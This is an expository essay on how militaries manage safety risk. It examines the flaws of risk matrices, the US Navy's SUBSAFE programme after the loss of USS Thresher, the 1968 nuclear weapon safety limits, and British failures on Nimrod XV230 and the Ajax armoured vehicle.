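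One of their remedies is to extend the grid with a safety column, a sixth consequence level for fatal accidents, and a likelihood level for anything at or below 1 percent. High and serious hazards would then appear individually, and medium and low ones only as a count. This avoids exaggerating the probabilities but, unlike Asiello's example, it puts a hazard with a 1-in-200 chance in the same row as one with a 1-in-10-million chance.

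Their other remedy is to rate the trouble the hazard might cause the programme. In their example, equipment is sensitive to shock and vibration in transit, so a ship's commander may refuse to carry it. They rate the refusal as likely, with a critical consequence, which makes it a high programme risk. The programme can respond by finishing its safety tests sooner, involving the ship's representative in planning them and arranging other transport.

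This second remedy fits the guide's definition of risk better than any translation of ratings, because a refusal is an event that could delay the programme, and an analyst can give it a sensible probability. It also gives the manager a reason to pay for safety tests early. But it does not measure the danger to the ship's crew. The programme could lower the risk of refusal by persuading the commander to take the cargo, without making the cargo any safer.

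### Criticism of risk matrices

Some of these problems affect every risk matrix. The best-known criticism is *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) by the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox. He named an earlier revision of the US safety standard among the documents that had encouraged organisations to use risk matrices. Cox showed mathematically that a typical matrix can correctly compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of risks. A matrix can give very different risks the same rating, or rate a smaller risk above a larger one. If more severe events are also rarer, choosing by matrix can be worse than choosing at random. Cox also argued that rating an uncertain outcome requires subjective judgement, so two people may give the same risk opposite ratings.

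Two examples from the programme risk guide show the ranking error: a 70 percent chance of losing $10 million and a 40 percent chance of losing $36 million. Both losses are between 1 and 5 percent of a $1 billion development budget, so in a programme of that size the guide rates both consequences as moderate. Because the $10 million loss is more likely, the guide rates that risk moderate overall and the $36 million risk low. Yet the expected loss is $7 million for the $10 million risk and $14.4 million for the $36 million risk.

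The safety standard can produce larger reversals, in which the risk with the smaller expected loss gets the higher rating. It rates a 2-in-a-million chance of losing $10 million in equipment as a serious risk, although the expected loss is only $20. A 9-in-10,000 chance of losing $9 million has an expected loss of $8,100 but is rated a medium risk.

*Improving Risk Matrices* (Levine, 2012) recommended logarithmic scales, on which each level is a fixed multiple of the one below, because they better separate risks of very different sizes. The safety standard's scale is close to logarithmic. Most of its steps are tenfold, although its remote level covers a thousandfold range. The programme risk guide uses equal bands of about 20 percentage points, so rare accidents do not fit on its scale. *Recommendations on the Use and Design of Risk Matrices* (Duijm, 2015) proposed a diagram with continuous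 scales as an alternative to matrices.

The Department of Defense partly answers the criticism by limiting how it uses the grid. It treats the grid mainly as a way to communicate, and lets programmes use dollars, months or mission losses instead of scores when they have the data. It tells them to avoid fractional scores such as 2.4, which suggest more precision than the ratings have. It also advises them to consider the combined effect of many separate risks, if necessary by simulating the whole schedule or budget.

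The safety standard's matrix can also be defended on the ground that its main use is to decide who must accept a risk, and expected loss would be a poor guide to that decision. At $50,000 per aircraft, the invented hazard looks like something a junior official could approve, but under the matrix a senior official must accept it because it could kill the crew. This defence does not help the programme grid much, because its ratings guide the use of money and engineers' time, and a ranking error can send both to the wrong risk.

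### Briefing a risk and accepting it

Under the programme risk guide, a programme can accept a risk, avoid it by taking a different path, transfer it to another organisation, or control it by making it less likely or less harmful. A programme that accepts a risk should first work out the money and time it would need if the event happened, then keep watching for changes. A risk management board approves the programme's actions, and a register records them. These steps somewhat qualify Asiello's observation that officials accept programme risks only implicitly, by hearing about them at reviews.

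A programme risk may therefore have a written record of acceptance. But the guide does not require that larger risks be accepted by more senior officials, that the people affected agree, or that someone sign the acceptance before the programme proceeds.

The lighter procedure is reasonable for most programme risks. The guide's sample register contains 80 risks, five of which the programme presents as its top risks. Getting a senior signature for each of the 80 would take a lot of time for little benefit. If a supplier delivers late, the programme can ask for more money or a new date. A fixed-price contract may move much of the financial risk to the supplier, though the government still bears some of the risk of delay because it needs the product. Safety risk is different because the crew of an aircraft cannot transfer the risk of being killed in it to anyone else.

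Putting hazards on the programme grid could lead people to confuse the two procedures. Reviewers might see a serious hazard beside a late software release, hear that engineers are working on both, and move on. The manager might then take their silence as permission to fly, even though a briefing does not replace formal acceptance. Forbes advised that hazards which threaten cost, schedule or performance should be "tracked and reported as program risks, but managed as ESOH risks".

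Air Force programmes did not always follow the rules for accepting risk. Forbes (2016) listed problems from the service's programme reviews in *Deficiencies in Understanding and Implementing DoD Acquisition Systems Engineering*. Some programmes had exposed people, equipment or the environment to known hazards before anyone accepted the risk. Some had changed the safety matrix without the right organisation's approval. Forbes also found programmes running system safety separately from their other environmental and health work, so that a fix for one hazard could create another.

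Forbes also objected to programmes calling hazards "closed". Programme offices routinely close programme risks, and the guide's sample register has a column for the planned closure date. The risk of turbine blades arriving late, for instance, ends when they are delivered. The Department of Defense advises programmes to check retired risks periodically in case they return. For hazards, Forbes wanted a new assessment whenever a change to the system could affect them, and a new acceptance whenever the risk level changed. A new engine that runs hotter could make a fuel line fire more likely years after the programme had closed the schedule risks for the old engine.

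## US submarines and nuclear weapons: safety requirements a programme cannot trade

Under ordinary US rules, a programme may keep almost any accident risk if a senior enough official accepts it. For two hazards, a submarine flooding and a nuclear weapon detonating by accident, the US government instead sets requirements that the programme manager cannot relax. The Navy adopted its flooding requirements after losing a submarine.

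### The loss of USS Thresher

On 10 April 1963 the nuclear submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive about 200 miles off the north-eastern US coast, killing all 129 people aboard. The Navy never established the exact cause, but *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2003) gave Congress the Navy's best reconstruction. A pipe joint failed and seawater flooded the engine room, where the crew could not reach the equipment needed to stop it. Spray short-circuited electrical components, the reactor shut down and the submarine lost propulsion. The crew tried to surface by using compressed air to blow the water out of the ballast tanks, but moisture in the air system probably froze and blocked the pipes.

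Thresher had about 3,000 silver-brazed joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last shipyard period, workers tested 145 of them with ultrasound, then a new technique, on condition that the tests did not delay the vessel. They found that 20, or about 14 percent, were substandard. If the rest were as bad, the submarine had more than 400 substandard joints. The shipyard had found the hazard and had a fair idea of its size, but the schedule limited the testing, and the Navy let the submarine sail.

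Investigators also found faults in the specifications, construction, maintenance and operating procedures. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *What Did Thresher Disaster Court Inquiry Find*, Vice Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, testified that the procedure for a deep dive in 1961 was unsafe and that he had it changed. Some records of the work on the submarine were incomplete or missing.

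The Navy created its submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, 54 days after the sinking and issued the certification requirements that December.

### How SUBSAFE works

SUBSAFE aims to keep water out of the submarine and to get the submarine back to the surface if water comes in. The Navy draws a boundary around the structures and systems critical to those aims and applies the requirements only inside it. Other programmes cover fires, weapons, the reactor and workplace injuries. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson argues in *Engineering a Safer World* that this narrow scope makes the extra rigour practical and easier to accept.

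Inside the boundary, the Navy certifies a submarine only on "objective quality evidence", meaning statements of fact based on observations, measurements or tests that someone can verify. A welder who joins a seawater pipe leaves a signed record, which the Navy keeps for the life of the submarine. If the record is missing, the Navy cannot certify the weld, even if the weld is sound.

The Navy does not use probabilistic risk assessment for this purpose, because the estimates are usually impossible to verify. Whether a weld record exists is much harder to dispute than whether a hazard is "remote" or "improbable".

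The Navy reviews the evidence on design, materials, fabrication and testing before a new submarine begins sea trials, and again before it allows unrestricted operations. It does the same after major overhauls. When a later repair disturbs anything inside the boundary, the people who authorise, perform and certify the work must sign for it.

Audits check whether all this happens. Some examine a sample of the work and records on one submarine, and others examine how a shipyard, an engineering office or headquarters works. A typical audit team has 20 to 30 people. About 80 percent of them come from SUBSAFE facilities around the country and can take what they learn back to their own workplaces.

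Authority over a submarine is split among three offices. The programme manager is responsible for cost, schedule and quality, but may choose only from design options that the technical authority has approved. The technical authority consists of engineers formally responsible for particular subjects. They set the standards and decide whether to accept any departure from them. The safety and quality assurance office runs SUBSAFE, audits the work and can challenge the other two.

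### When a repair threatens the schedule

Suppose that two days before a submarine is due to leave the shipyard, an auditor finds no record of a pressure test for a new seawater valve. The valve is probably fine, and another submarine is waiting for the dock. In an ordinary programme, engineers working for the manager might rate a fatal flood as improbable, and the manager could then accept the risk.

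Under SUBSAFE, the manager must either have the valve tested, which may take days, or ask the technical authority for a waiver. The responsible engineer must identify the risk of sailing without the test, discuss it with the programme and safety offices, and decide whether it is acceptable. Sullivan described such waivers as exceptions.

The manager then presents the submarine for certification, with representatives of the technical authority and the safety office in the room. Both must agree, and any of the three can stop the process, which keeps the submarine in port until someone resolves the problem.

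The separation has limits. In 2003 the programme executive officer for submarines both certified new submarines and had to deliver them. The deputy commander for undersea warfare, whose directorate contained the safety office, certified overhauled submarines. The three offices were independent of one another, but all belonged to the Navy. Britain later gave a comparable role in military aviation to a separate regulator. The Navy has since changed the senior posts. In February 2026 it named its first direct reporting portfolio manager for submarines, who oversees production of the Virginia and Columbia classes, according to DVIDS's *SUBFOR 2026 Change of Command* (2026).

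Leveson writes that when programme managers complain that SUBSAFE will make them miss their targets, the SUBSAFE requirements prevail, but only because top management supports them. That support lapsed in 1967, when USS Scorpion was due for a major overhaul and the Navy was under Cold War pressure to keep submarines at sea. The Chief of Naval Operations, the Navy's senior officer, allowed a shorter overhaul and deferred the SUBSAFE inspections. Scorpion returned to service without the new emergency system for blowing ballast tanks that the Navy had judged necessary after the loss of Thresher.

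Scorpion sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard. SUBSAFE probably would not have saved them, since the most likely cause was one of the submarine's own torpedoes exploding in the torpedo room. But the decision to defer the SUBSAFE inspections shows that an officer far enough above the programme could still trade the requirements for time.

### What the loss record can show

Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat by Sullivan's count, or 15 by Leveson's, about one every three years. By about 2010 it had lost only one more, Scorpion, which was not SUBSAFE certified.

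The comparison somewhat exaggerates the improvement. Only three of the losses on Leveson's list came after the Second World War, in 1949, 1958 and 1963, so the rate had already fallen to about one every six years. At that rate, the Navy would have lost about eight more submarines by 2010. It lost one, so safety probably improved. But the Navy was also replacing old submarines with new designs, and it had no similar fleet without SUBSAFE for comparison.

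The record also cannot show which part of SUBSAFE mattered most. The Navy lost no certified submarine in the 22 years before the safety office became an independent organisation in 1985, so better valves and pipes may have done more to prevent losses than the division of authority.

More direct evidence comes from January 2005, when USS San Francisco ran head-on into an underwater mountain, killing one crew member and injuring others. The front of the submarine was badly damaged, but the pressure hull did not flood, and it surfaced and returned to port under its own power. This is only one case, but it is the kind of emergency SUBSAFE is for.

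The absence of losses can also hide a decline in safety. In the mid-1980s, after audits had turned up discrepancies and several components had failed, a group of senior experts reviewed the programme. They found that success had made people complacent and that they were starting to treat the standards as goals rather than requirements. Until 1986 the Navy had audited only individual submarines. It then began auditing every level of the organisation, including headquarters, every two years.

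### The 1968 limits for nuclear weapons

Before the late 1950s, crews kept the nuclear material out of US nuclear weapons until shortly before use, which made an accidental nuclear explosion very unlikely. Later weapons had the material sealed inside, so safety depended on switches.

In January 1961 a B-52 bomber carrying two nuclear bombs broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina. According to Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident* (2014), the accident damaged or activated three of the four safety mechanisms in one bomb, and a single low-voltage switch prevented a detonation. The paper comes from Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers the weapons' safety systems.

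By the late 1960s, government agencies were calculating the chance of an accidental detonation in incompatible ways. Some assumed that a crash or fire had already happened, while others included the chance of the crash or fire in the figure. It was often unclear whether a number applied to one weapon or all of them, or to a year or a lifetime. In 1968 Carl Walske, the defense secretary's assistant for atomic energy, set three limits and said what each applied to:

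- **Normal conditions:** before a weapon receives its arming signal, the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation in ordinary storage and operation must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime.
- **Abnormal conditions:** the chance must not exceed one in a million for each accident, such as a crash or a fire, that the weapon is exposed to.
- **One-point safety:** if the weapon's high explosive goes off at a single point, as it might in a crash, the chance of a nuclear explosion must not exceed one in a million. The current threshold for a nuclear explosion is a yield equivalent to four pounds of TNT.

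The U.S. Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026) still contains all three limits. "Surety" is the department's word for safety, security and control over a weapon's use.

The lifetime limit has to be very low because there are many weapons. With 10,000 of them, a limit of one in a million per weapon would allow about a 1-in-100 chance of at least one accidental detonation. A limit of one in a billion reduces that to 1 in 100,000.

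A fixed limit can forbid a risk that the ordinary safety standard would let a fairly junior official accept. Suppose a weapon had a 1-in-2-million chance of detonating accidentally during its lifetime in normal conditions. That is a medium risk under the ordinary standard, so the programme manager could accept it. But it is 500 times the limit in the 1968 criteria, so the designers would have to change the weapon unless they got an exemption.

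### Proving one in a million

As with a rare engine fire, tests alone cannot prove that a weapon meets the limit on the probability of detonation in an accident. To be 95 percent confident, engineers would need about three million accidents without a detonation, and the US had recorded a few dozen.

Around the time of Walske's criteria, Sandia set up a safety department, whose engineers studied how components behaved in fires and crashes. Circuit boards melted and made new connections, and impacts or stray signals could force switches closed. The engineers showed the results to managers and defence officials in what they called a "burned board room".

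The engineers concluded that they could not predict every accident, so they made safety depend on a few parts whose behaviour they understood. Barriers keep stray electricity away from the detonators. A switch called a strong link lets the arming signal through only after receiving a complex pattern that an accident is extremely unlikely to produce, and it locks permanently if the pattern is wrong. A weak link is a part the weapon needs to detonate, and the engineers design it to fail in a fire before the barriers do.

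Engineers put several sets of these parts in each weapon. If two sets each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is one in a million. With a third such set, the chance that all three fail is one in a billion.

The calculation depends heavily on the two sets failing independently. If 1 percent of the failures in one set have a cause that also defeats the other, the chance of both failing rises to about 1 in 90,000, which is 11 times the limit for an accident. Weaver acknowledges that independence becomes harder to achieve as weapons become more complex. Engineers therefore still need judgement to claim a weapon meets the limit, as they do when rating an ordinary hazard, but they have to point to particular barriers and switches, which other engineers can inspect and test.

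The Department of Energy applies similar reasoning when its contractors assemble, move or dismantle weapons. It requires two independent safety measures against every credible way the work could cause a nuclear detonation or a violent reaction of the high explosive. Contractors have the authority and the duty to refuse work they consider unsafe.

### Exemptions and delays

The nuclear requirements have exceptions too. The official in charge of the Department of Energy's weapons programmes can grant an exemption if a separate technical authority agrees. If work on a weapon lacks the second independent measure but is adequately safe by other means, the under secretary for nuclear security can approve it. The department also describes the numerical limits as the position it takes when negotiating each new weapon's requirements with the military. In a manual, the U.S. Department of Defense (1996)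 told weapon safety groups to identify any design criteria that a weapon did not meet or that officials had waived.

Older weapons were a bigger problem than formal waivers. Almost every weapon in the 1970s stockpile needed alteration to get all the new safety features, but the military and the laboratories were reluctant to pay for it and mostly waited until they replaced or modernised each type. In 1990, 22 years after Walske set the limits, only half the stockpile had the features. That year, a panel told the U.S. Congress that reviews in 1985 and 1988 had addressed long-standing concerns about the stockpile's safety.

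Current policy still leaves safety improvements open to negotiation. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) calls for approved safety technology "to the maximum extent practical", consistent with operational feasibility. Engineers modernising the B61 bomb included some safety improvements but shelved more substantial ones because of cost and development time.

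### Where separation works

A safety requirement agreed in advance takes the decision away from a manager who has a delivery date to meet, and it means people do not have to reargue the value of safety shortly before a submarine sails. It also protects an engineer who finds a problem late, because the engineer only has to show that the work does not comply, rather than persuade the manager that a disaster is likely.

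Safety requirements that a programme cannot trade work best when the hazard is narrow and engineers understand the physics. The Navy can list the pipes and valves that keep seawater out, and it knows how to test them. Sandia could write a useful rule about fire only after learning what fire did to a circuit board. If engineers do not know how a system might fail, they can still require signatures and audits, but they may be inspecting the wrong things.

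The limits Walske set in 1968 cover nuclear explosions but not the spread of radioactive material without one. In 1966 a B-52 collided with a tanker aircraft over Palomares, Spain. The high explosive in two of the B-52's nuclear bombs went off and scattered radioactive material, but there was no nuclear explosion. The US removed about 1,400 tons of contaminated soil and vegetation. A weapon that behaved this way would not have breached Walske's limits. The Department of Energy now requires features that reduce such contamination but sets no numerical limit for it.

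Fixed requirements also add expense and delay. About 40,000 people work in SUBSAFE, many for private contractors. The Navy's sea systems command had hired over 1,000 engineers since 1998, for a net gain of 300, but Sullivan still worried in 2003 about having enough people to oversee submarine work. SUBSAFE's higher quality requirements had also made parts such as seawater piping scarce by the time of Scorpion's overhaul, which made it harder to comply on schedule.

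That pressure continues. Public shipyards finished only 11 percent of major submarine maintenance periods on time between 2016 and 2025, according to a government audit cited in The Vanguard USA's *Navy Says Submarine Maintenance Delays Fell Over 40% in FY26* (2026). The figure does not show how much of the delay, if any, SUBSAFE causes, but delays this common give managers plenty of reasons to ask for exceptions.

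Critics object that a strict rule for one hazard can take money and attention from hazards that kill more people. *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, a 1995 paper by the Los Alamos Study Group, an advocacy group, argued that upgrades to nuclear weapon safety produced several orders of magnitude less safety per dollar than other federal safety spending. It added that, with the possible exception of clean-up crews, nobody was known to have been injured by a nuclear weapon in an accident. This is a fair argument against unlimited spending on a weapon that already meets the criteria, but a weaker one against the criteria themselves, because a few decades without a detonation are weak evidence of the risk of a rare event that could kill hundreds of thousands of people.

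The objection is harder to assess for submarines. In May 2024 a sailor aboard USS Helena, which was in port, died after touching a 440-volt electrical panel that workers had improperly returned to service after maintenance (Davis, *Tag, You're It*). SUBSAFE does not cover electrocution. The Navy had not ignored the hazard, since it has a separate manual of more than 100 pages on isolating equipment during repairs, and nothing in Davis's account suggests that SUBSAFE drew effort away from preventing electrocution.

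## Britain's Nimrod and Ajax: an independent safety regulator before and after

The US Navy reserves its strictest safety rules for a few hazards, such as flooding in submarines. Britain has taken a broader approach, with a safety regulator that is part of the Ministry of Defence but outside its programmes. The ministry created one for military aircraft after a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people, and later made it part of a wider authority that also covers land vehicles. The army's Ajax armoured vehicles have severely tested that authority, with soldiers reporting injuries from riding in them in 2020 and 2021, and again in 2025.

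### Safety cases, ALARP and duty holders

British programmes must produce a safety case, which is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. For a fuel line near a hot engine casing, the claim might be that a leak will not start a fire, and the evidence might include temperature measurements and a test of the shut-off valve. Anyone who doubts the claim can see which evidence to challenge. An American hazard tracking system records similar facts about each hazard, but the US safety standard makes an overall safety assessment optional.

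Defence Standard 00-056 contains the ministry's safety requirements for contractors. Contractors must find hazards, reduce the risks and supply evidence for the safety case, but they can choose most of their methods. Like its American counterpart, the standard binds them only through their contracts.

The safety case for a land vehicle has three parts, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Ajax Noise and Vibration Review* (2021), an internal investigation led by David King, the ministry's director of health and safety. Part 1 sets the safety requirements. In Part 2, the manufacturer and the ministry's buying agency, Defence Equipment and Support (DE&S), argue that the design is safe. In Part 3, DE&S and the army argue that the army can operate the vehicle safely.

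A British programme must also reduce each risk until it is as low as reasonably practicable, or ALARP. The test comes from civilian safety law. In a 1949 case about a miner's death, the Court of Appeal explained that an employer may omit a precaution only if the money, time or trouble it requires is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

Suppose an army expects a hazard in its trucks to cause 1.8 deaths on average over the fleet's life. A £2 million redesign that removes the hazard would cost about £1.1 million per death prevented. British officials commonly value preventing a death at around £2 million, so the redesign is worth the money even on an ordinary cost-benefit comparison. If it cost £6 million, or £3.3 million per death prevented, it would fail that comparison, but the army would still struggle to call the cost grossly disproportionate.

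ALARP therefore gives British officials an outside test, whereas the US standard defines acceptable risk as whatever the appropriate official will accept. The remaining risk must also be tolerable, so an official cannot keep a very high risk just because every fix is expensive. But ALARP depends on the estimate of the risk as much as the American matrix does. If engineers think a fire is a thousand times less likely than it is, the cost of a sensible fix will look grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

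A duty holder is accountable for keeping the risk to life from a dangerous activity as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) and tolerable, and can refer the risk upwards. In the army, the chain runs from a delivery duty holder, who may command the unit doing the work, through an operating duty holder to the senior duty holder, who is the head of the army. British duty holders usually command the people exposed to the risk, whereas US acquisition officials accept risks on behalf of people who mostly work for someone else. The British role is therefore closer to that of the American user representative, but with personal responsibility for the risk.

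### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. The Nimrod was a reconnaissance aircraft derived from the Comet airliner. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), an independent inquiry for the government, concluded that fuel had either overflowed from a tank during refuelling or leaked from the fuel system. The fuel ignited when it reached an exposed part of a duct carrying hot air from the engines.

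Engineers had created the hazard in stages over about 20 years. The duct was part of the original design of about 1969. Around 1979 they connected it to an extra air-conditioning unit, which kept the duct hot for long periods in flight. Permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment, added around 1989, gave fuel another way to escape.

The Nimrod's safety case, written in the early 2000s, should have identified the danger. *The folly of ‘paper safety’*, safety consultancy Risktec's article on the review, dates the military's safety case regime to 2002, so engineers were examining an aircraft that had already flown for some 30 years. BAE Systems and the ministry's Nimrod project team drew up the case, with QinetiQ, a defence technology company, as independent adviser.

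Haddon-Cave called the safety case "lamentable". BAE Systems had left about 40 percent of the hazards open, which meant they needed more work, and about 30 percent unclassified, because nobody had properly rated them. When its staff handed over the results, they did not tell the ministry how much work remained. The project team then rated the outstanding hazards on poor evidence, and QinetiQ supported the work without reading BAE's reports.

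Haddon-Cave thought the people involved had treated the job as paperwork because they assumed an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway. They had a further chance to reconsider in November 2004, when a hot-air duct burst in another Nimrod.

He also blamed the ministry's priorities. Between 1998 and 2006 the ministry went through repeated cuts and reorganisations, including a target to reduce the cost of its logistics organisation by 20 percent in five years. In his account, financial targets displaced airworthiness as senior staff's first concern. A former senior RAF officer told him that an ambitious officer had to be on top of airworthiness in the 1990s, but on top of the budget by 2004. The Nimrod project team could meet its cost targets while every aircraft had a fuel hazard, much as an American programme manager can meet the baseline while a hazard remains.

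The Nimrod case also shows the limits of independence, because the project's independent adviser did not do the checking. Haddon-Cave wanted safety cases that people would read, and proposed renaming them "risk cases". According to Risktec, his principles included making safety cases succinct, writing them in-house and keeping documents to a minimum.

### The regulators

Haddon-Cave made 90 recommendations, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. In response, the ministry created the Military Aviation Authority in 2010. The authority writes safety rules for military aircraft, certifies designs and audits the organisations that build, maintain and fly them. Military aviation also adopted duty holders, partly because it had been hard to identify the person responsible for an aircraft's safety in a large organisation. The rest of defence later adopted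 them too.

In 2015 the ministry brought the aviation authority and its other safety regulators together in the Defence Safety Authority. Its head does not answer to the programmes or to the heads of the army, navy and air force, though the authority is still part of the ministry.

The regulators belonged to one authority but had different powers. The authority independently certified new equipment for use in the air and at sea. The land regulator required programmes to have a safety case and prescribed its structure, but it did not approve the contents, and nobody in the authority certified specially designed army vehicles such as Ajax.

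### Ajax: the warnings and injuries of 2018 to 2021

Ajax is a family of six types of tracked armoured vehicle, from a scout with a 40mm cannon to a repair vehicle. General Dynamics won the contract to design them in 2010. In 2014, before the company had finished demonstrating the design, the ministry ordered 589 production vehicles. The early order locked in £600 million of savings and secured a further £125 million discount.

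Concurrency, the overlap between development and production, grew on Ajax from an expected 3 years and 4 months to 7 years and 9 months by December 2021, according to the National Audit Office (2022), Parliament's spending auditor. The ministry's 2021 review found that the overlap had probably exposed more people to noise and vibration, because one regiment was training on early vehicles while another unit was still finding out what was wrong with them.

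The main events ran as follows:

| Date | Warning or injury | Response |
|---|---|---|
| December 2018 | Crews get motion sickness in the manufacturer's trials | DE&S warns of high vibration and tells crews to limit their exposure using General Dynamics' calculator |
| December 2019 | The army's trials unit reports excessive vibration and asks for a rapid engineering fix | General Dynamics agrees that the vehicles need measuring instruments, but the 2021 review finds no evidence that it fitted them |
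| January 2020 | Government scientists warn that the calculator may underestimate exposure | DE&S continues to rely on it |
| February 2020 | The trials unit's commanding officer recommends postponing the trials | Trials start on 9 March, with crews free to stop if they feel symptoms, and pause two weeks later because of the pandemic |
| July 2020 | Five soldiers report possible vibration symptoms | DE&S limits the hours that anyone may spend in a moving vehicle |
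| August 2020 | Three soldiers report possible hearing loss | The Household Cavalry begins training on Ajax the next month |
| September 2020 | Navy specialists suggest cutting the top speed from 30 to 20 km/h, and scientists report an error in the calculator | The army postpones the next trials, but nobody lowers the speed limit and the cavalry keeps training |
| November 2020 | Tests find that production vehicles are also too noisy | The official in charge of the programme bans driving on 9 November |
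| June 2021 | After trials resume in early 2021, more soldiers report symptoms | The ministry halts all driving under its control on 25 June |

British regulations limit a worker's daily noise exposure to 87 decibels at the ear. The maximum noise on Ajax was around 117 decibels. Because the decibel scale is logarithmic, a headset would have had to block 99.9 percent of the sound energy to bring a full day at that level within the limit. The safety case had assumed that the army's standard headset would reduce the noise enough, but the headset did not count as protective equipment.

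The calculator used to decide how long soldiers could safely ride in Ajax was the other weak point. General Dynamics, the vehicle's manufacturer, had built it from a fairly small set of data, mostly its own, and it left out some sources of noise and vibration. Everyone who used the calculator was therefore relying on the manufacturer's estimate.

By December 2021, the ministry had identified 310 people exposed to noise and vibration from Ajax. Of these, 238 had returned to duty with no effect on their health, 17 were still seeing specialists, and 40 had declined an assessment or not yet had one. Another 11 needed long-term limits on their exposure to noise, though seven of them had hearing problems before they worked on Ajax. The remaining four had left the forces, some for reasons related to hearing loss. The ministry had not established that Ajax caused the hearing loss but thought it might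 have contributed.

### Who could stop the trials

Several people had the authority to stop trials. Crews could end a run if they felt symptoms, but this gave little protection against hearing loss, which a soldier may notice only after the damage is done. The trials unit's commanding officer was the delivery duty holder, and the army's director of capability was the operating duty holder above him. DE&S could withdraw the advice that allowed trials to proceed. The senior responsible owner, the official accountable to Parliament for delivering the programme, banned driving in November 2020 and again in June 2021.

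In February 2020 the commanding officer wrote that relying on the manufacturer's unverified data was "unethical", but he sent the objection up the ordinary chain of command, and nobody formally raised it through the duty holders. He then accepted DE&S's assurance that procedural limits and the calculator would keep crews safe. Scientists at the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) had questioned the calculator in January, but DE&S's advice to the army did not accurately reflect their warning.

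The duty holder system failed even though the duty holder saw the danger before the trials began and had the power to refuse them. The DE&S official responsible for the vehicles' safety told him that crews could operate them safely within limits, and he had no measurements of his own to contradict that advice.

The formal duty holder route was first used in June 2021, when the commanding officer told the director of capability that he would no longer hold the risk. The halt came nine days after the unit raised its concerns with the duty holders, but this does not prove that the route worked better. A test centre's report on vibration arrived in the same period, and *Report of the Armoured Cavalry Programme (Ajax) Lessons Learned Review* (Sheldon, 2023) cites it as the reason for the halt.

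The regulator had an earlier opportunity to act in March 2020, when members of an army technical safety team went outside their chain of command to raise their concerns with the land regulator. Its staff wrote a report called "Serious Safety Concerns with AJAX", issued it in early May and withdrew it on 7 May. The Ministry of Defence attributes the withdrawal to weak evidence and a lack of consultation. Those may have been good reasons to improve the report, but the regulator never reissued it. The first soldiers went to the medical centre two months after the withdrawal.

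### What the 2021 and 2023 reviews found

King's team thought the evidence available by August 2020 should have been enough to stop the trials, but DE&S and the army kept asking for more data. This was partly because the army tacitly expected soldiers to put up with the discomfort of vibration and did not believe it was harming them.

Poor reporting made the evidence look weaker than it was. Between June 2020 and June 2021, the trials unit recorded 75 noise and vibration events in its own spreadsheet. The army's central office for incidents had received only 12 reports by November 2020. The manufacturer's crews said they had not experienced the problems, which gave managers a reason to treat the soldiers' accounts as one side of a dispute.

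The review also found that the ministry did not give safety the same weight as cost, schedule and military capability in its decisions. The 2014 scrutiny report supporting the production order had sections on affordability and schedule but no details on safety. The ministry's approval process had no role for a health and safety specialist, so nobody in it was responsible for asking how the overlap between design and production might affect the people testing the vehicles.

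Clive Sheldon, a barrister, spent a year on a second review, which focused on how people in the ministry passed on bad news. His main finding about the schedule was that officials treated July 2020 as an "immovable" date for initial operating capability, when the army has enough working vehicles and trained crews to begin using them. When DE&S forecast a 15-month delay in about December 2018, officials kept the date and reduced the number and capability of the vehicles required to meet it.

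By September 2019 the army's programme director put the chance of meeting even the reduced target at 10 percent, but reports to the ministry's headquarters still described it as "challenging" but "achievable". Because nobody could move the date, safety problems were left to procedures. In December 2019 General Dynamics and DE&S signed the second part of the safety case but acknowledged that they could not fully show that the design was safe. They said that limits on how crews used the vehicle would make it safe to operate. The American safety standard ranks such procedures last among ways to reduce risk. In September 2021 the National Audit Office counted 27 limitations on the use of Ajax, 22 of them concerning safety.

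Sheldon found that safety concerns got "stuck" between organisations. DE&S discouraged Dstl's scientists from sharing technical worries directly with the army's safety team. Staff in the army's capability directorate thought certain concerns strictly belonged in the duty holder chain and that it was not their job to pass them up the management chain. Others kept problems to themselves until they had firm evidence, partly to avoid bothering overworked seniors and partly because raising a problem felt like admitting failure. The director of capability, who was also the operating duty holder, learned only in autumn 2020 that crews had reported injuries, and the procurement minister heard in November.

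Sheldon saw no evidence of misconduct and did not think the ministry needed a new structure. He wanted many smaller changes, including a designated person outside the chain of command to whom staff could take their concerns.

The government's first response was fairly positive. In *Ministerial statement on Ajax Lessons Learned Review*, Cartlidge accepted 15 of Sheldon's recommendations outright and nine in principle, and pointed to a new Acquisition Safety Cell. Markson (2023), in *MoD creates more routes for officials to raise safety concerns following review*, reported that by November 2023 the ministry had completed half of the recommendations and given officials more ways to raise safety concerns. In January 2023 the ministry's most senior civil servant told MPs that engineers had found a workable solution to the noise and vibration.

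### Ready for operations, then halted

The next attempt to declare initial operating capability came in 2025. After the earlier injuries, the procurement minister had insisted that nobody make the declaration without involving ministers. The army approved the declaration on 15 September, according to an MP quoted by Parallel Parliament (2026). Luke Pollard, the minister for defence readiness and industry, announced it on 5 November.

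The day before, Pollard had asked five senior people for reassurance about safety: the programme's senior responsible owner, the commander of the field army, the head of the army, his deputy, and the national armaments director, who oversees procurement. None of them represented the Defence Safety Authority. *UK MoD to spend another £2.2 billion to fix Ajax* (Felstead, 2026) reports that they told him the safety problems were in the past. According to UK Defence Journal's *Ajax programme boss sacked after safety failures*, he had heard that Ajax was "demonstrably safe".

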